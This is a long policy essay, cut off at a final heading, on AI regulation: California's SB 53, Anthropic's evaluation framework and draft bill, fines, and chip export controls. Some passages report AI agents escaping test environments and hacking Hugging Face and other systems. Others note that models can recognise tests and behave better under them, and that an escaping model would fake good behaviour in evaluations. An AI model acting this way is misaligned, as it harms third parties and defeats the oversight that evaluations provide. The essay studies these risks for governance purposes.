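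- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. That conclusion is understandable, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was presumably well below $1 billion. Only the law's item on deception comes close, and it excludes some behaviour in evaluations and requires an increased risk of catastrophe. Yet the incident was one of the most informative events of the year about how AI agents behave when nobody expects them to misbehave. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from METR's investigation, but had no right to them under SB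 53.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Both Constantin and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*) connect the request to the break-in.

Even when a company reports an incident, the public may learn little about it. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised summaries. Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions. Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its special protections. These cover employees responsible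 for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

If Amodei's forecast is right, the first official summaries of incidents could also arrive at about the same time as the powerful AI they are meant to warn about. He forecast in January that powerful AI might arrive between January 2027 and January 2028. California's first summary is due at the beginning of that period, and New York's at the end.

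California could fix some of this by lowering its threshold to include serious break-ins and near misses, much as aviation authorities collect reports of planes that almost collided. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. But a lower threshold would not solve the problem of models that behave well in tests.

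Amodei also doesn't say what would count as the "truly strong evidence" that he thinks should lead to proportionately strong rules. Without a standard fixed in advance, anyone who dislikes regulation can always say that the evidence isn't good enough yet. He would presumably object that standards fixed in advance often turn out to be silly, which was the lesson of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Even so, a rough standard that legislators can revise seems better than none, because people would have to say beforehand what would change their minds.

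Amodei quickly changed his mind about what to ask for. In June he wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency to binding rules. The evidence he stressed was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic would have known about without any disclosure law. This suggests he is willing to respond to evidence, but hardly shows that disclosure laws produce that evidence.

### What governments should do and what politics allows

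Greenblatt has a different objection to the ladder. He wishes Amodei had separated what a reasonable government should do, given Amodei's beliefs about AI, from what Amodei thinks should happen when there is little political will. Greenblatt guesses that if enough people wanted very strong government action and a backlash was unlikely, Amodei would support it without further evidence of *risk*, though perhaps with more evidence of what AI can do. The distinction also applies to evidence, since what would persuade a reluctant legislature differs from what should persuade a reasonable one.

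The essay mixes two arguments for limiting government action, one about what governments should do and one about what they can do. Amodei believes some action is necessary, but he wants it limited partly because it coerces people who doubt the risk and may be right. The second argument appears when he discusses autonomy risks, where he says he thinks the doubters are mistaken but that "we should be pragmatic about the amount of opposition we expect to see". Weak rules were correct in January if the first argument is what matters, but if the second is, they were a compromise, and readers should know that Amodei thought the situation called for more.

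In June Amodei was more open about this. He wrote that measures such as disclosure laws and chip export controls "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". He also repeated that good rules had been hard to design while the form of the risks was unclear. Politics wasn't his only reason, then, but it was evidently an important one, and Greenblatt was right to ask about it. When someone with Amodei's knowledge asks only for disclosure, politicians may reasonably conclude that he thinks the danger requires nothing more.

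Some critics are less charitable because of Anthropic's record on an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and let the state's attorney general sue them. Mowshowitz considers the bill "remarkably surgical" and says Anthropic used the argument for surgical intervention to attack it. He accepts disclosure as a fine place to start, but asks where Anthropic would go next, given how reluctant it has been about even very modest proposals.

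That criticism is a little harsh. Amodei wrote two public letters about the bill. In the first, he asked for substantial changes, including less enforcement before any harm had happened. In the second, written after the legislature had made many of the changes, he said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei now says he had "mixed feelings" about "a 2024 California law", but it was a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom later signed the narrower SB 53. Anthropic was one of many that weighed in on the 2024 bill, and Pho recalls that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against it.

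But lukewarm support from the AI company best known for safety can't have helped a bill facing so much opposition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said after the Hugging Face break-in that Newsom should have chosen the original. A stronger law might have been full of the badly drawn requirements that Amodei feared. Two years later, though, the first well-known case of AI agents breaking out of a test and into another company's computers didn't count as an incident under California's law.

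## Mandatory testing, penalties and the power to block a release

In January, Amodei wrote that dealing with AI's risks would take "actions taken by governments that bind everyone". The disclosure laws he supported require developers only to publish information, report incidents and keep their own promises. His essay proposes no regulator to examine models, no test that a model must pass, no penalty for releasing one that fails, and no power to stop a release. A company that honestly reported that its new model was dangerous, and then released it anyway, could well have complied with every law Amodei was defending, unless its own safety framework ruled out the release.

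In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to go "beyond transparency" to binding regulation. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Anthropic published a more detailed legislative proposal with the essay.

### An aviation agency for AI

Amodei wants AI models to go through technical testing and auditing, and he wants the government to block or reverse the release of any that fall short. He compares frontier AI with aircraft, cars and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to show the FAA that the design meets written standards. The FAA can refuse to certify it, and can ground every aircraft of that type later if it turns out to be unsafe.

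Under his plan, a qualified third party tests every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester may be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government can then block a model that presents "unacceptable risks", but only for those four risks and with protections against political favouritism.

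Anthropic (2026) supplies the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which works roughly like this:

1. The company tests its own models for the four risks, publishes a summary of the results, and publishes a report on its overall level of risk at least every six months.
2. An independent evaluator reads the unredacted report, tries out the company's most capable models and questions its staff. It then publishes a review saying whether it agrees with the company about the risk.
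3. A government agency checks that all this happened, that the evaluator was qualified and had enough time and access, and whether the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.
4. If something is wrong, the agency can seek a fine or a ban on deploying further models until the company puts it right. In extreme cases it can seek limits on models already in use.

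This is much weaker than aviation law. An airline can't fly a new plane until the FAA approves it, but an AI company could release a new model unless the agency objected. The evaluator reviews the company's latest risk report, so a model might be on sale for months before any outsider gave an opinion on it. Anthropic also recommends the disclosure and evaluation duties outright, but lists the blocking powers under "possible approaches". Still, its plan goes further than the one its main rival, OpenAI, published eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's evaluator can't block anything.

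The proposal is also narrower than the essay. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations *and* either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so more models would meet it. But a start-up with no revenue that trains a very large model would have no duties under Anthropic's plan, while it has at least a few in California. Anthropic's definition of a reportable incident keeps California's condition that a loss of control must cause death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in probably would not have been reportable under it either. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists loss of control as an incident without that condition.

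Some people think aviation is the wrong comparison. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied a century of crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. Nobody could learn in the same way from a large enough AI catastrophe. Amodei partly concedes this. He writes that the most powerful systems may soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, and that governments may then need more aggressive measures. In June, as in January, he didn't want governments to adopt such measures before the danger justified them.

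### Who judges the model?

To certify an airliner, engineers must show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which conventionally means a probability of less than one in a billion for each hour of flight. They can estimate such rates from tests on parts and the records of millions of earlier flights. Anthropic's standard is whether a model poses "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite its safeguards. Nobody knows how to turn that into a number, so two competent evaluators could examine the same model and disagree in good faith.

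The choice of evaluator would therefore often decide the result. Suppose that five firms evaluate models, and that each has a 20% chance of passing a particular dangerous one. If the government assigns a firm at random, the model has a 20% chance of getting through. If the company can sound out all five and hire the most lenient, and the firms judge independently, the chance is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

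Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". It suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also suggests licensing evaluators and paying them from a common industry fund so that none depends on the company it is judging.

Even an experienced agency can rely too heavily on the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes before regulators grounded it in 2019. An AI agency would start with far less expertise in AI than the FAA had in aviation.

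Another difference from aircraft is that Claude can sometimes tell when somebody is testing it, and may behave better as a result. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison. The company programmed them to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to watch what models do in real use, which is one reason a power to reverse a release may matter more than a power to block it.

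Ho, in *AI Regulation*, warns that technical people propose rules that may be illegal and lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible. Amodei accepts much of this. His June essay cites the point, associated with Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and the Collingridge dilemma, that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He answers that the risks are now definite enough to regulate, and he lists hacking and loss of control together. His answer is convincing for hacking, because an evaluator can give a model a protected computer and see whether it breaks in. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because a model that meant to escape would have a strong reason to behave well during the test.

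Anthropic admits that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". METR's review of AI research at Anthropic, which took a small team eleven weeks, gives a rough idea of how big it would need to be. Two such reviews a year for each of six companies would take 132 weeks of a team's time, or between two and three teams working all year. METR looked at only one of the four risks, so covering all of them might take about ten teams. That isn't many people for an industry of this size, but it would be harder to find ten teams that understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies for money.

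### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of doing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove this in federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

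Critics mostly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, gives the fullest account of the objections. The draft requires outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves, without a licence or standards. Companies can pay the evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

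The court would decide every question "without deference" to either the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law.

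The requirement of an imminent risk seems to me the hardest part to defend on any reading of Amodei's June essay.

Even if everyone agreed that a model would help one more terrorist group build a biological weapon within the next three years, the Commerce Department might well fail to prove that an attack was imminent, because nobody could say when or where it would come. The FAA, by contrast, doesn't have to show that a plane with a badly designed wing is about to crash in order to ground it.

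Requiring the government to go to court does not in itself make a proposal weak. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would also have the government go to court to halt a dangerous system. But it treats court action as a last resort behind other safeguards, and it covers development and internal use as well as use by customers.

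Hashim also objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Since the draft overrides state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, only Congress could strengthen the rules later. This is odd coming from Anthropic, which wrote when it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025 that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes. Hashim does think the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research improve on the FRONTIER Act.

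An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the draft simply put the company's June proposals into legislative language, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, gave a longer reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the ideas as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like to become law. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

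The October draft only partly follows Anthropic's June framework. The framework does offer court enforcement as one option, along with limits on the agency's discretion. But it also says that Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets a similar condition. The draft overrides state laws even though it uses several of the weaker options, so it does not meet Anthropic's condition.

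Amodei took a stronger line on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators embedded in companies, and two concerning the pace of AI progress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the passage on blocking releases, in which Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

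| | June framework | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Independent, perhaps with licences and ratings | Certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| Grounds for blocking | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk above a fixed threshold | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
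| Who decides | An agency or a court, depending on the option | A federal court | The government, through an administrative process |
| What it can block | Deployment | Release or use | Release, and also training and deployment inside the company |
| State laws | Stay in force unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Give way on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Can go further in most areas |

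The extension to work inside companies is the most important change. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so a power to block releases would not have stopped them. Amodei also now says that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him about lawsuits and state laws. But these are principles in an essay, whereas the October draft was a bill, so the next text that Anthropic sends to Congress will be better evidence of what the company is prepared to accept.

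### What a fine is worth

The laws already in force rely on fines. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones once the RAISE Act takes effect in January. Since 2 August, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

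The maximum European penalty is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is larger. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage begins to exceed €15 million near the American revenue threshold. The table treats a euro as worth a dollar.

| Law | Maximum fine | Firm with $500 million in revenue | Firm with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% of revenue | 0.002% |
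| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| EU AI Act | 3% or €15 million | 3% ($15 million) | 3% ($1.5 billion) |

The larger firm takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. It would need eleven days to take in the European maximum.

These sums matter for the classifiers that Amodei fears companies will drop to save money. Suppose the larger firm spends $20 billion a year on running its models, and that classifiers account for 5% of this, or $1 billion. If it quietly switches them off and so breaks its own safety framework, California would have to prove a thousand separate violations to take back what it saved in a year. A European fine of $1.5 billion would exceed the saving, but the firm might not get caught. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, the expected fine exceeds the saving only when

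$$p \times 1.5 > 1$$

so *p* has to be more than two-thirds. Firms also worry about lawsuits and their reputation, which may deter them more than a Californian fine does.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, helps explain why American penalties are so low. The most demanding state bills failed, and the ones that became law were modest and matched what the industry already did. In its June framework, Anthropic calls for penalties that rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. That is closer to the European approach, though Anthropic doesn't name a percentage.

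The AI Act also lets the Commission restrict a model's access to the European market. This is the closest power in force to the one Amodei wants. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

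### How Washington blocked two models without a law

The US government showed in June that it could already stop a company from offering a model. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

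Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block models. When it blocked Anthropic's models, it used a tool designed to control sales abroad, without the published tests, independent evaluators or equal treatment he had asked for. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

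This is the best evidence for the objection that a power to block models gives officials too much discretion. A government could use the power to punish or favour particular companies and call the decision a matter of safety. Hashim thinks the experience explains why Anthropic's October draft made blocking so difficult. He quotes Mowshowitz's complaint that the company worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone.

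The episode also shows that officials can make arbitrary decisions without a specific law, by applying an old power more broadly. A good law could limit their discretion, and Anthropic's June framework contains a sensible way to do so. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The government could then act within days but would have to defend its reasons within weeks. The October draft protects companies much more, but the government would be slower to act when a model really is dangerous.

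The administration's other main initiative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

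California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The state had found no reportable incident under its own AI law, but it could still sue over the same event. A ruling against OpenAI would show other developers that they could be held liable, but it would come long after the harm.

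| Measure | Does it bind a company? |
|---|---|
| June executive order | No. Companies choose whether to give early access |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Yes. Anthropic had to withdraw them |
| White House Accord | No. The commitments and deadlines are voluntary |
| California's suit | Not yet. It depends on a judgment or a settlement |

But companies face more pressure than the formal answer suggests. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a developer might hesitate to refuse a voluntary request from the same government.

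### Rules that suit the companies

A common objection to such proposals is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Large firms can afford testing more easily than small ones. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, that would be 4% of revenue for a firm with annual revenue of $500 million, but 0.04% for one with $50 billion. A company in Anthropic's position might welcome such a rule because it holds back smaller rivals.

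To the charge that Amodei wants regulation only to keep competitors out, Ojha replies in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that he argued for it when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept doing so as Anthropic caught up and took the lead. She describes him as "selling rocket fuel while begging for a fire code". The thresholds in Anthropic's plan also answer the charge, because they exempt most small firms.

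It doesn't answer a subtler version of the charge, about the content of the rules. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer evaluators it can choose, courts that defer to nobody and states that can't add rules of their own. The October draft had all three. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University whom Stanton interviewed, says there must be AI expertise that AI companies don't own. Without it, legislators have to rely on those companies to tell them which rules are workable.

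Congress may soon have a chance to write its own law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their Senate leaders have said AI will be a top priority. Cohen expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate. Blocking a model already has support beyond Anthropic and its critics. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would have let the federal government block models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws.

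## Chip export controls and whether AI development can be slowed

A law that lets the US government block a dangerous model does little about models from other countries. In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the development of powerful AI "fundamentally untenable". In September he wrote that AI companies must slow down, though his views on China and chips had hardly changed.

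### The argument against stopping

In January, Amodei argued roughly as follows:

1. The recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power.
2. If one company doesn't build it, others will, nearly as fast.
3. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on.
4. The technology is so valuable, economically and militarily, that nobody could persuade those countries to stop, and there is no meaningful way to enforce a deal.

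A law that bound every company in the democracies would remove the worry about rival companies. Whether AI development can be slowed therefore depends mostly on what authoritarian countries, above all China, would do.

"Untenable" also conflates the claim that democratic countries can't slow down with the claim that they shouldn't. They could slow down by passing laws. Amodei argues that this would be foolish because China would overtake them. But that depends on how far ahead they are and how much they slow down, and a country with a long lead could lose some of it and still be ahead.

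Amodei accepts this and bases his alternative on it. He wants to deny autocracies the chips and chip-making equipment they need to build powerful AI, which he thinks could delay them by a few years. Democracies could then use some of that time to build it more carefully and still win comfortably. Laws and industry standards would restrain the race between their own companies. In a footnote, he says the delay can't last longer than a few years because China will eventually build its own chips.

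Amodei understates this by calling it a "slight moderation". In January he thought powerful AI might be one or two years away, so one extra year could have doubled the time available to prepare.

### How chip controls are meant to work

The recipe in Amodei's first step is simple, but frontier models need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Governments can restrict this hardware because only a few firms know how to make it, even though they can't ban a recipe that thousands of researchers already understand.

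US controls have to cover both chips and chipmaking tools, because otherwise China could buy finished chips or import the tools and make its own. Amodei also opposes selling data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He says blocking all these sales may be the most important single action anyone can take, partly because he fears that a Chinese lead could end in an AI-enabled dictatorship.

Chips also matter after training because they limit how many copies of a model can run at once. If a rival could run 50 million genius-level AIs, a government with 7% of the rival's computing power could run only 3.5 million, even if it had the best model in the world.

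The plan can work only if computing power mainly determines who leads, China cannot replace the missing chips for several years, and not too many chips get past the controls. The democracies must also use the time they gain to work on safety. The controls don't make them do this, and a company with a lead has strong commercial reasons to use it to develop new products instead.

### Leaks, loopholes and Huawei

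In January, Amodei's complaint that American policymakers had largely rejected chip controls was more accurate than his claim that the controls mostly just work. That month the Commerce Department began reviewing, case by case, applications for licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them.

The controls also had gaps. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Remote access is a loophole because a Chinese company can rent chips in a third country without importing any. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from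 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026).

Even so, China was short of computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The Chinese site had about 7% of the American one's capacity. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The comparison suggests that Huawei hasn't come close to filling the gap, though it covers only two sites and doesn't measure each country's total computing power.

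Huawei's chips are useful, though. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December that they already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). Answering users' questions usually demands less of a chip than training a frontier model.

In December, Mowshowitz listed three bills that Amodei supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. As introduced, AI Overwatch would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales, and Chip Security would require exported chips to be able to report their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect. A policy that needs this many changes hardly "just works", but the changes seem worth making if the aim is to keep chips from China.

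### The case for selling chips to China

Supporters of chip sales argue that the revenue helps American firms design better chips. They also argue that Chinese developers will write software for Nvidia's chips as long as they can buy them, so Huawei will struggle to sell its own. On this view, a ban gives Huawei a protected home market and speeds the growth of a Chinese chip industry that will eventually make the controls useless.

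Amodei scorns the idea that America wins by spreading its technology, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and bragging that Boeing made the missile casings. He gives a better answer in a footnote, where he argues that China can't become "addicted" to American chips because it is determined to develop its own chip industry whatever the United States does. In his view, selling China chips only helps it during the many years that will take.

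The disagreement is partly about timing. If powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, Huawei has little time to benefit from a protected market, and withholding chips from China matters a great deal. If it arrives in the late 2030s, a ban might by then have helped China build a chip industry as good as the American one. Amodei says he would oppose sales even in that case, but his position relies on his claim that China would develop its industry about as fast with American chips as without them, and he gives no evidence for this.

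Chinese critics suspect a commercial motive. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint from the state-run Global Times, quotes an expert who calls Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". Anthropic would benefit if Chinese rivals had fewer chips, but Nvidia would benefit from selling chips to them, so the companies' commercial motives don't settle the argument over export controls.

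### How long does a lead last?

A lead in computing power can be turned into a lead in time. Suppose that one side has *G* times as much computing power as the other. Suppose also that the follower's *effective* computing power, which counts both new chips and more efficient ways of training, grows by a factor of *g* each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present position after

$$T = \frac{\ln G}{\ln g}$$

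years. If the two sites that Epoch AI compared were typical of the two countries, *G* would be about 14. With an invented but plausible *g* of 4, the lead is worth 1.9 years. Now suppose that progress doubles in speed, so that each year brings what two years used to. Then *g* is 4 × 4 = 16, and the same lead is worth less than one year.

A buffer that seems long enough at today's pace of AI development could be much too short when democracies most want to use it. This worry is more than theoretical, because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

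The calculation assumes that both sides speed up together. If only the leader has AI good enough to help with AI research, only the leader speeds up, and its lead grows. Amodei expects something like this, and says the first country to use AI to build better AI may be very hard to catch. But the follower might acquire similar AI soon afterwards, and the remaining gap would then close quickly.

A lead in chips is also different from a lead in models. In January, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity. But in late 2026 the best openly available Chinese models were only some months behind the best American ones. Anthropic blames part of this on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company told Washington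 in July that Chinese rivals were using unauthorised distillation to close the gap rapidly. If so, a Chinese company with few chips can still get some of the benefit of American chips through distillation.

After DeepSeek surprised American companies in early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five companies in the US could build models at or near the frontier, and that one in China now could too. He thought this made export controls even more important. That makes sense if chips are the main thing still holding such a company back, but one could also conclude that the controls had failed to keep China from the frontier.

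The size of the lead also limits how much time a slowdown can add for safety work. Suppose that American companies are six months ahead and halve their speed while China continues as before. After a year they have made six months' progress, and their lead is gone. They have gained six months for safety work, the same as if they had stopped completely for six months. To win "comfortably", as Amodei wants, they would have to give up much less of their lead.

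### Theft and spare computing power

Greenblatt thinks AI companies' security is so weak that the most capable governments could easily steal their models. He says it is unclear whether the United States or China can get a meaningful lead without much better security. Without it, American companies would be paying for research that China gets almost for free. But the United States can steal models too, so he concludes that if security stays poor, it may not need to keep racing just to keep up.

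Stealing a model does not give a country the chips to run millions of copies of it or to train the next one. Export controls would therefore still be useful after a theft, but they would protect a lead in the number of copies a country can run rather than in how capable each copy is.

He also suggests a more deliberate way to use a lead in computing power. The leader could use only as much computing power on capabilities as its adversary does, and put the rest into safety. With a 14-fold advantage, 13/14 of its computing power, or about 93%, would go to safety. Progress would slow by itself, and safety researchers would have far more computing power than they do now.

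But cutting the computing power for capabilities buys less time when AI is speeding up research. The formula above gives a rough idea if *G* now stands for the size of the cut:

| | Normal speed (*g* = 4) | Double speed (*g* = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 14-fold lead over a rival | 23 months | 11 months |
| Cutting computing power to a fifth | 14 months | 7 months |
| Cutting it to a tenth | 20 months | 10 months |

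Greenblatt concludes that a lead in computing power probably allows a moderate slowdown. He thinks the risk of AI takeover would be substantially lower if the leading company had two or three years and used them well for safety work, but he doesn't expect that to happen. Companies also use their chips to serve paying customers, and no chief executive will easily give up nine-tenths of the chips left for research if a nearby rival doesn't do the same.

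### An option to slow down

By June, Anthropic was more open to a slowdown than Amodei had been in January. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark, describes how far AI had taken over the work of building AI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase in May. On a standard task of speeding up a program that trains a small model, Claude's improvement rose from threefold to about 52-fold in a year.

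Claude's judgement about what to try next was less impressive. In the researchers' test, a Claude model acting as judge preferred the AI's suggestion 64% of the time when a human colleague had made a poor choice, but only about 20% of the time when the human had chosen well. Favaro and Clark say full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come before most institutions are ready for it.

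Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the *option* to slow down or temporarily pause frontier development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, overstated this by describing it as a call for an industry-wide pause. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It had no way to verify that they had, and promised to research one.

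Verification is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the same chips can serve many purposes. Anyone who cheats while the others pause may take the lead. The parties also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Treaties such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear missiles show that verification is possible, but the inspections and trust behind them took decades to build. According to Favaro and Clark, a pause by Anthropic alone would mostly just change who was in front.

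This already softens Amodei's January argument, in which he took the lack of enforcement as given. Anthropic now treated it as an engineering and diplomatic problem that people might solve.

Greenblatt had made a similar objection to the January essay. He thinks the United States and China could verify and enforce a deal to slow down, but lack the political will. The best deals would be harder to enforce than the easiest arms control treaties, but some deals would be very easy to enforce. For example, each side could destroy a large part of its computing power. Inspectors would then need to count chips and look for hidden ones, but not work out what the chips were doing.

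If each side destroyed 80%, the ratio between them would stay the same, which would appeal to the country in front but not to the one behind. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. Export controls could help if Washington were prepared to relax them in return for a slowdown it could verify.

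### We must slow down

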